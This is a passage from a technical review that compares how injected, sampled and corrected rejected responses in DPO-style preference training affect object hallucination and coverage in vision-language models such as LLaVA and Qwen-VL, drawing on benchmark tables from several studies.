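The same paper also reports the HalRate after the fine-tuning stage of OPA-DPO, before the model had trained on any rejected responses. It was 23.2 percent, much lower than the rates for POVID, HALVA and HA-DPO. DPO without the fine-tuning stage gave 22.6 percent, and the two together gave 11.6 percent. Good chosen responses can therefore account for a large improvement on their own, so a low HalRate doesn't necessarily mean that a method had better rejected responses.

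The training loss also affects hallucination rates. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, SENTINEL's sentence-level training gave a hallucination rate of 4.3 percent, while ordinary DPO on the same number of complete captions gave 10.1 percent. In OPA-DPO, removing a loss term that compares intact and damaged images raised CHAIRi from 4.3 to 9.9 percent but CHAIRs only from 13.0 to 14.7. Without that term, about 16 percent of the AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence. This may have inflated CHAIRi, which counts every mention of a false object.

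Methods with the same kind of pair also differ greatly from each other. HA-DPO and OPA-DPO both use corrected pairs, yet their HalRates are 35.6 and 11.6 percent. Sampled and injected methods overlap in the results that Lu and colleagues report:

| Method | Kind of pair | AMBER CHAIR | Object HalBench CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Sampled | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| APASI, 130,000 pairs | Injected | 3.5 | 23.2 |
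| CSR | Sampled | 4.4 | 28.0 |
| POVID | Injected | 5.2 | 33.6 |
| APASI, 23,000 pairs | Injected | 6.0 | 38.1 |
| SIMA | Sampled | 6.6 | 41.6 |

SIMA has the model rank its own responses using reference answers. It does worse than every injected method in this table, while the larger version of APASI, which uses no verifier, nearly matches RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V used less data but had a much larger model check its captions. These scores can help someone choose among released models for a particular use if one team tested them all the same way. They can't separate the effect of sampled errors from the effects of the data, the verifier and the training loss.

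### Tests on which RLAIF-V does worse

RLAIF-V lowers accuracy on some tests that don't involve writing captions. On the adversarial version of POPE, Yang and colleagues measured 81.6 percent accuracy for RLAIF-V, compared with 84.9 percent for the model before preference training and 84.8 percent for POVID. Precision rose from 89.1 to 95.0 percent with RLAIF-V, so its "yes" answers were more often correct. OPA-DPO's scores show the same pattern, which Yang and colleagues attribute to that model answering "yes" less often.

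Since half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, accuracy and precision are enough to work out the other figures:

| Out of 1,500 questions of each type | No preference training | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects that the model recognised | 1,194 | 1,000 |
| Absent objects that the model claimed to see | 146 | 53 |

Training with RLAIF-V prevented 93 false claims but caused the model to miss 194 more real objects. This could still be an improvement in an application where inventing an object is much worse than missing one.

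The same shift appeared after OPA-DPO's fine-tuning stage alone, with 82.5 percent accuracy and 95.4 percent precision. That stage used chosen responses from the RLAIF-V dataset and no rejected ones. The caution may therefore come from that dataset's content rather than from sampling the rejected responses. CSR also uses sampled pairs, but its POPE F1 in the APASI paper is 87.0 percent, compared with 85.9 for the untrained model and 78.9 for RLAIF-V.

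Some of the loss on POPE may depend on the prompt. When the model was told to describe the image before answering, the larger version of APASI rose from 85.0 to 87.4 percent, while the untrained model improved by only one point, to 86.9. Lu and colleagues did not report RLAIF-V's score with this prompt.

The largest loss is on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about charts, illusions and other images that are easy to misread. Peng and colleagues report these results, in percent, along with VQAv2, a test of general questions about images, and TextVQA:

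| Method | HallusionBench | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 46.86 | 78.5 | 58.2 |
| POVID | 46.59 | 77.2 | 56.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 35.43 | 75.2 | 55.1 |
| SENTINEL | 47.56 | 78.4 | 58.2 |

The untrained model is no better than guessing on HallusionBench, so it had little ability to lose, but a fall of 11 points is still large. SENTINEL also trains on sampled pairs but shows no such loss. Its pairs are single sentences, and it trained for one pass through the data, while RLAIF-V used complete responses and four rounds of four passes each. Either difference might explain why SENTINEL did less damage.

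Zou and colleagues report the opposite for RLAIF-V. Its POPE accuracy is 88.1 percent, against 84.9 for untrained LLaVA-1.5, and its two HallusionBench scores rise from 3.9 to 26.9 and from 11.5 to 30.1. These two scores are stricter than ordinary accuracy because a model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. A model that gives the same answer to almost everything can therefore be right on nearly half of the single questions but on very few groups, which might explain part of the conflict on HallusionBench. The POPE scores may come from different versions of the test, since Zou and colleagues include RLAIF-V only for reference.

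RLAIF-V's results on open-ended questions are mixed. On the 60-question LLaVA-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that its score for detailed descriptions rose from 74.4 to 83.7, its score for conversation fell from 84.1 to 75.8, and its overall score hardly changed.

### Results on newer models

Several papers apply these methods to models newer than LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the percentage of Object HalBench captions with a hallucination before and after training.

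| Model | Source | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Lu and colleagues | APASI (injected) | 38.1 | 28.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Peng and colleagues | SENTINEL (sampled) | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Lu and colleagues | APASI (injected) | 44.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Peng and colleagues | SENTINEL (sampled) | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Peng and colleagues | SENTINEL (sampled) | 15.0 | 4.7 |
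| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zou and colleagues | DPO on a fixed dataset | 40.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zou and colleagues | OPPO on a fixed dataset | 40.7 | 35.8 |

Both injected and sampled pairs reduced hallucination in Qwen2-VL-7B. But the model's hallucination rate before this training was 44.4 percent in one paper and 14.3 percent in the other, so the tests can't have been equivalent. The corresponding rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the same two papers differ by less than two points. Newer models may adjust the length of their descriptions more when the prompt or length limit changes, which could explain the larger gap for Qwen2-VL-7B.

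Zou and colleagues propose OPPO, whose loss compares the same correct response across three versions of an image: one with the relevant region enlarged, the original and one with added noise. The response should become more likely as the evidence for it becomes clearer. On Qwen2.5-VL, they compare OPPO only with DPO, mDPO and CHiP, another extension of DPO. Their table includes HALVA results only for LLaVA-1.5.

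Their small gains on Qwen2.5-VL are consistent with the argument for on-policy data. They trained it on 8,000 pairs, some of them drawn at random from the RLAIF-V dataset, whose developers had used other models to collect it. For SENTINEL, Peng and colleagues generated new pairs with each model they trained, and Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination rate fell by more than two-thirds. This comparison is only weak evidence because the two studies had different starting rates and used different training losses.

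Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, tested four vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They adapted RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO to these models and compared them with their own method, RC-DPO. Object HalBench CHAIRs scores, in percent, were:

| Method | R1-Onevision | MM-Eureka | ThinkLite-VL | OpenVLThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.7 | 34.0 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
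| RLAIF-V | 38.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 40.0 | 29.0 | 30.3 | 27.0 | 31.6 |
| RC-DPO | 21.7 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 24.3 | 21.5 |

The two methods that did best on LLaVA-1.5 in Yang and colleagues' comparison had little effect here, and each made at least one model worse. Kong and colleagues found that OPA-DPO's loss acted faster on the final answer than on the reasoning, and that hallucinations remained more common in the reasoning. Training on pairs with identical reasoning and different answers worked about as well as ordinary OPA-DPO. In their tests, answers contained hallucinated objects only when the reasoning did too, so correcting the answer alone left the likely source of the error in place.

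RC-DPO adds a term that compares how likely the same correct answer is after good reasoning and after damaged reasoning. To find good reasoning, a program searches many of the model's own attempts, which a verifier scores. To damage the reasoning, the program takes another attempt and deletes the 20 percent of tokens with the highest attention to the image. This resembles injection because a program damages a response, but it removes evidence instead of adding a false statement.

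RC-DPO's success therefore doesn't clearly favor either sampled or injected errors. Kong and colleagues did not include POVID, HALVA or APASI among their baselines, and neither they nor Zou and colleagues trained a newer model on injected captions for comparison. APASI's results on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL show that injection can still help models newer than LLaVA-1.5, but they don't show which kind of pair works better, because no sampled method was tested under the same conditions.

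## Controlled experiments that change how the rejected response is made

A controlled experiment changes one part of the training and keeps most of the rest the same, whereas benchmark tables compare finished methods. The Apple study comes closest to a fair test of injected against sampled pairs. In it, Amirloo and colleagues trained one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, on many kinds of preference pairs.

The study reports each method's best result across several learning rates, batch sizes, values of $\beta$ and numbers of passes through the data. A method is therefore unlikely to have lost only because a setting didn't suit it, but the best of many runs is also partly due to luck. The untrained model scored 80.85 on LLaVA-Bench in most of the study's tables and 78.96 in another. That difference gives a rough idea of the noise, so a gap of two points on that test means little.

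### Injected, sampled and mixed pairs with the same prompts

The main comparison used the images and prompts from POVID's 17,000 examples in three ways:

- ordinary DPO on the stored pairs, whose rejected responses contain GPT-4V's injected errors;
- online DPO, in which the model writes two responses to each prompt during training and a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, picks the better one;
- mixed DPO, which uses a stored pair half of the time and a newly sampled pair the other half.

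Amirloo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the prompts from RLHF-V, whose stored pairs were made by correcting hallucinations instead of injecting them. In the table, MMHALBench-V scores range from 0 to 6 and the other columns from 0 to 100. Higher is better in every column.

| Prompts | Pairs | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
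| POVID | Injected | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID | Sampled | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V | Corrected | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V | Sampled | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.82 |

With POVID's prompts, training on injected pairs gave better results on the two hallucination tests, while training on sampled pairs gave better results on the two tests of general ability. The gap on MMHALBench-V is small, about 12 points in total over 96 answers that can each earn up to six. The 1.6-point gap on POPE is clearer, since training on sampled pairs left that score almost unchanged. Training on a mix of the two kinds of pairs kept most of the advantages of both.

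This is the opposite of the result in the benchmark tables, where RLAIF-V's sampled pairs easily beat POVID. The most likely reason is that the verifier, LLaVA-1.6-34B, ranked whole responses instead of checking them claim by claim. Whole-caption scoring barely reduced hallucination in the RLAIF-V experiments. Amirloo and colleagues mention claim-by-claim checking as a promising alternative but left it for future work. Their experiment therefore compares injected pairs with weakly verified sampled pairs.

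The 34B judge picked the right response in 98.6 percent of POVID pairs, 93.9 percent of RLHF-V pairs and 90.9 percent of VLFeedback pairs. But in all three datasets, the two responses differ because someone edited one of them or because they often come from different models. Two samples from one model can be much more alike. In a published example, the question is how many people are in the pool. One response describes a young man surfing small waves in the pool, and the other describes the same surfer but points out that he is in the ocean. The judge chose correctly here, but many sampled pairs may contain no such clear error. Amirloo and colleagues explain the weaker hallucination scores this way.

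A weaker judge made the results worse. When LLaVA-1.6-7B judged its own responses, the MMHALBench-V score was 2.72, about the same as before training, and the MM-Vet score fell to 40.73. Including a reference answer in the judge's instructions made no significant difference, perhaps because the open models of the time followed long instructions poorly.

The experiment also changes the chosen response, which is an answer from LLaVA's own training data in POVID's pairs and the better of the model's two attempts in the sampled pairs. This probably explains why coverage rose by five points with POVID's chosen answers but hardly changed with the model's own. Coverage also rose when the researchers kept POVID's chosen answers and replaced GPT-4V's errors with other errors.

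The low LLaVA-Bench score for injected pairs also depends on the number of training pairs and the loss. Training on a random 5,000 of the POVID pairs instead of all 17,000 gave 81.89. Training on the full set with IPO or SLiC, two alternatives to the DPO loss, gave 82.34 and 81.99. All three scores are within a point of the score for sampled pairs, and IPO also brought MM-Vet back to 43.99. The weakness may come from too much DPO training on these pairs rather than from the injected errors themselves.

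With RLHF-V's prompts, the sampled pairs did better on every measure in the table, although the lead on MMHALBench-V is negligible. Mixing in the corrected pairs brought no clear benefit. These results fit Yang and colleagues' concern that DPO learns poorly from edited chosen responses, but most of RLHF-V's rejected responses also came from other models, so in most pairs neither response was LLaVA-1.6's own text.

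The choice of prompts matters too. Training on sampled pairs gave an MMHALBench-V score of 2.94 with POVID's prompts and 3.27 with RLHF-V's, although the model never saw a stored response from either dataset. That difference is more than twice the gap between injected and sampled pairs on POVID's prompts. Anyone who compares two published datasets without accounting for their prompts can easily mistake an effect of the prompts for an effect of the errors.

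### Different errors with the same chosen responses

Other experiments in the Apple study change only the rejected response. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 POVID pairs and replaced GPT-4V's errors with errors from BDHS, a method in which LLaVA writes the errors with most of the image hidden. They generated the BDHS errors either once before training or continually during it. They made a similar replacement in pairs based on VLFeedback, where the chosen responses came from LLaVA-1.5-7B and GPT-4 had injected the errors.

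| Chosen responses | Source of the errors | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| POVID | BDHS, before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
| POVID | BDHS, during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 43.12 | 74.09 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4 | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 | 70.13 |
| VLFeedback | BDHS, before training | 88.10 | 2.87 | 86.68 | 43.39 | 72.43 |

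In both sets, BDHS errors made before training led to slightly higher POPE scores and better coverage than the outside editor's errors, but to lower scores on MMHALBench-V. On LLaVA-Bench, BDHS was 4.4 points better in one set and 2.0 points worse in the other. Neither source of errors is clearly superior, but BDHS costs far less than GPT-4V.

If a model learns more from its own errors, BDHS should have had a larger advantage. But the errors LLaVA makes with 99 percent of the image hidden aren't necessarily the ones it makes when it sees the whole image. The experiment compares deliberately induced errors from two sources and doesn't include ordinary sampled errors.

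Generating BDHS errors during training raised MMHALBench-V from 2.71 to 2.99, the largest difference among the POVID rows. This is consistent with the argument for on-policy data, since the errors change as the model does. But using both GPT-4V's errors and fresh BDHS errors gave only 2.81, lower than using either alone. If neither result is due to chance, adding a second kind of error can weaken the effect of the first.

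Zhou and colleagues ran a similar ablation for POVID itself on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They kept the chosen answers the same and took the errors in the rejected answers from GPT-4V, from LLaVA with a noised image, or from both. The two CHAIR scores are percentages, and lower is better.

| Source of the errors | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
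| GPT-4V | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| LLaVA with a noised image | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Training on the outside editor's errors gave better results on all four measures than training on the model's own errors. This contradicts a simple rule that the model's own errors are best, but those errors came from noised images, which often lead the model to write nonsense it would hardly ever write otherwise. Errors the model writes are not on-policy if the method used to produce them distorts its usual behaviour enough.

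It is also uncertain whether the noised-image errors add anything to GPT-4V's errors. In the POVID paper, adding them lowered CHAIRs by another 7.8 points, but the combined version also trained for one more pass than the first stage. In the Apple study, adding them lowered MMHALBench-V from 2.93 to 2.64 and LLaVA-Bench from 81.89 to 80.15. The decline surprised Amirloo and colleagues, who had followed the published code. They suspect that the nonsensical responses caused it, although they also used a newer model and fewer pairs.

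### Injected errors against other models' errors

Another way to change only the rejected response is to start from VLFeedback, which contains ranked answers from 12 models. Each pair uses a high-ranked answer as the chosen response and a lower-ranked one as the rejected response. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 of these pairs and replaced each rejected response with a copy of the chosen one in which GPT-4 had introduced errors. One of the examples they gave GPT-4 as a guide replaces a book title with the title of a different but equally believable book about quilting.

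They then varied the source of the prompts and chosen responses while GPT-4 continued to inject the errors:

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | POPE | MMHALBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various models | Lower-ranked answers | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 |
| Various models | Injected errors | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 |
| Prompts from LLaVA's training data only | Injected errors | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 |
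| GPT-4V only | Injected errors | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B only | Injected errors | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 |

The first two rows are the controlled comparison. Injected errors raised MMHALBench-V by 0.33 per answer, or about 32 points in total over the 96 answers, and LLaVA-Bench by 3.6, but lowered MM-Vet, which tests knowledge and reasoning about images, by 5.2 points. A lower-ranked answer may be worse because it is vague, incomplete or badly reasoned, while an injected error differs from the chosen answer mainly in its facts. That would explain why the injected pairs helped with hallucination and did less for general ability.

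The advantage on MMHALBench-V disappeared in the other three rows, where the chosen responses or prompts were less varied. MM-Vet scores also recovered somewhat. The effect of injecting errors therefore depends on the chosen responses and prompts used with them. The lower-ranked answers aren't a good substitute for sampled errors, because none of the 12 models that produced them was LLaVA-1.6-7B. The experiment shows that injected errors can be as useful as natural errors from other models.

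Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's injected errors with existing datasets by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on each with DPO. CHAIRs was 56.3 percent with VLFeedback, 54.0 with human-ranked pairs of LLaVA responses, 44.6 with RLHF-V and 39.6 with POVID's GPT-4V errors alone. The human-ranked pairs are the closest of these to sampled pairs, but people judged complete responses, and the preferred one could still contain errors.

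The datasets in that comparison differ in size and prompts. Amirloo and colleagues removed the difference in size by drawing 5,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The MMHALBench-V score was then 3.35 with RLHF-V, 3.00 with VLFeedback and 2.93 with POVID, almost the reverse of the CHAIRs ranking. On POPE, POVID was still first with 88.18, ahead of VLFeedback (86.31) and RLHF-V (84.39). Training on RLHF-V reduced coverage from 68.13 to 64.68, while training on POVID raised it to 71.80. These results don't support a single ranking of the three datasets, because each measure rewards a different mix of accuracy and detail.

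### How much the chosen response matters

*Understanding the effect of the rejected response* is easier with a formula for what DPO would learn from unlimited data. Suppose that the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, a distribution $\pi_l$. The loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_l(y\mid x,m)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

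If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the best solution is $\pi_w$. The trained model writes exactly like the chosen responses, including their remaining errors. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of text-only models, uses this special case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. It concludes that once the two responses differ enough in quality, making the rejected one even worse has limited benefit.

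The Apple results seem to conflict with this, because chosen responses from GPT-4V were no better for training than those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model. MMHALBench-V scores were almost identical, and the LLaVA-Bench score was slightly lower with GPT-4V's text.

Two features of the experiment may explain this. GPT-4V had ranked the LLaVA responses as the best available for their prompts, so they were better than LLaVA's average. The rejected response was also a corrupted copy of the chosen one. If both responses have GPT-4V's style and level of detail, training on the pair does little to teach the model either, and it learns mainly from the injected error. The formula doesn't apply directly to such pairs because the rejected response depends on the chosen one.

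### Traces of editing

The reward models that Amirloo and colleagues trained on POVID or RLHF-V pairs did far worse than guessing on the other dataset, as if they had learned to recognise edited text. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each reward model got right.

| Base model | Training pairs | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | 99 | 24 | 56 |
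| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLHF-V | 12 | 86 | 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 98 | 76 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 61 | 54 | 81 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POVID and RLHF-V | 97 | 68 | 63 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VLFeedback | 76 | 53 | 82 |

The reward models scored 24 and 12 percent on the other datasets, so they must have picked up a cue that both datasets share but label in opposite ways. They should have scored above 50 percent if they had learned to compare text with images, and about 50 percent if they had learned something peculiar to one dataset.

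Editing fits this description because the unedited response is the chosen one in POVID and the rejected one in RLHF-V. But Amirloo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Another feature whose difference between chosen and rejected responses is reversed across the two datasets, such as length, could produce the same pattern.

Training on both datasets removed most of the conflict because the model could no longer rely on one rule. But the LLaVA-1.5 version was right on only 53 percent of VLFeedback pairs. It may have learned a separate rule for each dataset without getting much better at judging images.

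Before any reward training, LLaVA-1.6-7B was asked to compare the two responses to an image, and it picked the right one in 93 percent of POVID pairs and 82 percent of RLHF-V pairs. After reward training on POVID, its accuracy rose to 99 percent on POVID but fell to 34 percent on RLHF-V. The two procedures differ, since the model explained its choice as a judge but gave only a number as a reward model. Still, the drop on RLHF-V suggests that the model learned to rely on the easy cue instead of a judgement it could already make.

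*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies the same problem with the same three datasets and a different model, InternVL2-8B. It treats each dataset as a separate environment and attributes poor generalisation to correlations within the text alone, which a reward model can use without the image. This explanation is broader than editing, since style and length are also properties of the text.

The cue caused problems when Amirloo and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. With the reward model trained on POVID, the responses collapsed under both algorithms they tried, PPO and RLOO. A reward for sounding unedited gives little guidance here, because none of the new responses are edited. Training would then reinforce whatever accidental features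 raised the score.

Reinforcement learning was stable with a reward model trained on VLFeedback, but it did not clearly beat ordinary DPO. The best PPO run scored 87.54 on POPE and 3.09 on MMHALBench-V, compared with 88.09 and 3.07 for DPO on POVID. VLFeedback has 80,000 examples and more varied responses than POVID, so POVID's smaller size may partly explain the collapse seen with it.

DPO on POVID's pairs did not collapse, and it improved both hallucination scores. A preference for unedited text would not obviously help a model answer POPE's yes/no questions, so the model probably also learned something about images. DPO also doesn't need a separate reward model that can score new text. The reward-model test doesn't measure how much of DPO's training signal is wasted on editing traces.

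### Changing the wording but keeping the model's errors

Two other experiments test whether off-policy wording is harmful. Neither tests injection itself, because in every version the rejected responses contain the trained model's own errors.

Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in each of SENTINEL's 8,600 sampled pairs. They told it to change the tone, structure and word choice but keep every detail, so a hallucinated object stayed in the rejected sentence. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on either the original or the rewritten pairs.

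| Training pairs | Object HalBench, captions | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER F1 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 27.9% | 74.1 | 31.1 |
| Original | 4.3% | 2.6% | 79.3 | 32.6 |
| Rewritten | 4.8% | 2.9% | 78.0 | 31.3 |

The rewriting made both sentences less likely under the model, and training ended with a higher loss and a smaller gap between the two. Peng and colleagues conclude that keeping the model's own style is important. But on 300 images, the difference between 4.3 and 4.8 percent is one or two captions, and training on rewritten pairs still reduced the number of captions with hallucinations by more than 90 percent. Scores on AMBER and MM-Vet also declined slightly, so rewriting may do some real harm, but it is minor compared with the effect of having verified examples of the model's errors.

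This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that DPO can't learn from off-policy text. It is consistent with the weaker claim that the model needs to learn from the mistakes it actually makes, regardless of how they are worded. GPT-4 also rewrote both responses, so its style couldn't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

Yang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared OPA-DPO with a version that skips supervised fine-tuning on the chosen text before DPO. The table shows each model's coverage and the percentage of its AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

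| Model | Examples | Hallucination rate, with fine-tuning | Hallucination rate, without | Coverage, with fine-tuning | Coverage, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4,800 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2,400 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4,800 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2,400 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 49.8 | 49.7 |

The fine-tuning lowered the hallucination rate in all four comparisons, by 39 to 53 percent. For each model, it did better with 2,400 examples than DPO alone did with 4,800. In three of the four comparisons, coverage was nearly the same with and without the fine-tuning, so the additional improvement in those three didn't come from naming fewer of the objects present.

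But the fine-tuned model was also trained for two extra passes over the chosen text, and for the 7B model that stage alone lowers the rate about as much as DPO alone. Fine-tuning followed by DPO works better than DPO alone on these pairs, but showing that the benefit comes from making the chosen text on-policy would require comparison with a version fine-tuned for equally long on other accurate descriptions.

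### Mixed data and newer tests

If different kinds of pairs correct different errors, combining them might be better than choosing one kind. Peng and colleagues added 6,000 SENTINEL pairs to about 4,400 examples from HA-DPO, whose pairs contain corrections written by GPT-4. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the combined data with HA-DPO's settings.

| Training data | Object HalBench, captions | AMBER F1 | HallusionBench | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
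|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 37.0% | 78.0 | 47.74 | 56.7 | 30.6 |
| HA-DPO and 6,000 SENTINEL pairs | 8.0% | 84.2 | 48.72 | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| 8,600 SENTINEL pairs | 4.3% | 79.3 | 47.56 | 58.2 | 32.6 |

Adding the sampled pairs reduced the number of remaining captions with hallucinations by more than three-quarters. The combination did worse on captions than SENTINEL's full dataset alone, although it used fewer SENTINEL pairs and different training settings. Its clearest advantage is on AMBER F1, which is measured with yes/no questions. HA-DPO's data include questions with right and wrong answers, while SENTINEL's pairs are all sentences from descriptions, so the two may well complement each other. Since HA-DPO's pairs are corrected, the result doesn't show that injected and sampled pairs would combine as well.

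The mixed training in the Apple study is more direct evidence for that, and a later experiment on newer models found a similar pattern. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) compared training Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rejected responses prepared in advance, on an online dataset alone, and on both. The prepared responses came from images altered to mislead the model or, in one variant, altered with random noise. Training on both gave the best results on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen2-VL and six of ten for Qwen2.5-VL. The benchmarks cover general ability as well as hallucination, and a count of wins doesn't show how large they were. As with BDHS, the prepared errors came from restricting or distorting the image, not from an editor inserting false objects into a caption.

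*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested a verifier by training a 2B model with DPO on three sets of pairs of its own responses. The verifier labelled the first set, a reward model picked the best and worst responses for the second, and the third consisted of random pairs. All three sets used the same 500 prompts for each of four tasks.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | CHAIRi on COCO |
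|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 8.3% |
| Verified | 3,462 | 7.3% |
| Picked by the reward model | 2,000 | 7.9% |
| Random | 1,999 | 8.2% |

The paper interprets this as a mild reduction in hallucination that hardly depends on the labels. The labels may matter more than that, because random pairs lowered CHAIRi by only 0.1 points, while verified pairs lowered it by 1.0. But the verified set was 73 percent larger, which could explain some of the difference. The reward model's set was the same size as the random one and lowered CHAIRi by only 0.3 points more.

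Sampling alone therefore barely helped this model, and even the verified pairs helped it much less than SENTINEL's or RLAIF-V's pairs helped LLaVA-1.5. The 2B model hallucinated less to begin with, so it had fewer errors to learn from, and it had only one round of DPO. The result makes it harder to treat the weak sampled pairs in the Apple study as typical of sampling, because changing the verifier can matter as much as switching from injected to sampled errors.

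## Whether lower hallucination scores come from naming fewer objects

A model can lower its hallucination rate without judging images any better, simply by leaving out every object it is unsure about. The photograph of the dog on the couch contains a dog, a couch, a remote control, a book and a potted plant. Suppose a model is sure of the first three, misses the plant, and gives the book and an imaginary television the same moderate probability. It can name both doubtful objects or neither:

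| | Names all five objects | Names only the three it is sure of |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | 20% | 0% |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% |
| F1 | 80 | 75 |

F1 combines coverage with precision, the share of named objects that are in the image. The second caption has a perfect CHAIR score, but the model still can't distinguish the book from the television.

Some low hallucination scores in benchmark tables do come from naming fewer objects. In a comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, the training method REVERSE had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AMBER, 10.2 percent against 35.0 for untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its coverage was 26.9 percent, about half that of the untrained model.

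### Hallucination and coverage often fall together

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for this pattern in six methods that change how a model chooses words as it writes, without training it. On LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a hallucination correlated positively with coverage (0.73 on COCO images and 0.70 on AMBER). Each correlation rests on only seven points, the six methods and the unmodified model, so the exact values mean little.

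On LLaVA-1.5, a method called CEI lowered CHAIRs from 46.6 to 31.0 percent, but coverage also fell, from 79.6 to 68.6 percent. Some methods reduced hallucination without losing coverage. AFTER, for example, slightly reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER while raising coverage by almost three points. Fazli and colleagues did not test preference training.

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, got a similar result by intervening on some of the model's attention heads. Captions shrank from 61 to 30 words on average, and coverage fell from 78 to 70 percent. When they limited all captions to 64 tokens, the intervention still lowered CHAIRs from 28.0 to 21.5 percent, although it still made captions much shorter.

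Hallucinations cluster towards the end of captions, so changing when a model stops can have a large effect on its hallucination score. At every step, the model generates either another word or a special end-of-sequence token that ends the caption. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5 became more likely to stop when they added noise to the image, and less likely when they placed a second image beside it. The decision to stop therefore seems to depend partly on how much of the visible scene remains undescribed.

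Ordinary fine-tuning on long captions lowers the model's probability of stopping at each point where the training caption continues. Yue and colleagues changed the loss to remove this effect and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its usual data. CHAIRs fell from 50.0 to 36.8 percent, and coverage fell from 77.1 to 74.3. The training used no preference pairs, so part of the improvement credited to such pairs might also come from a change that has little to do with recognizing objects more accurately.

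### How the 2026 audit matches coverage

In November 2026, Lee tested how much of the improvement from preference training a model without that training could match by ending its descriptions earlier. The audit used released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on sampled pairs (RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR) or corrected pairs (HA-DPO). Each model described 500 COCO images in response to "Please describe this image in detail."

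| Model | CHAIRi | Coverage | F1 | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.4% | 80.5% | 76.9 | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 78.7 | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 76.5 | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75.7 | 2.2 | 75 |
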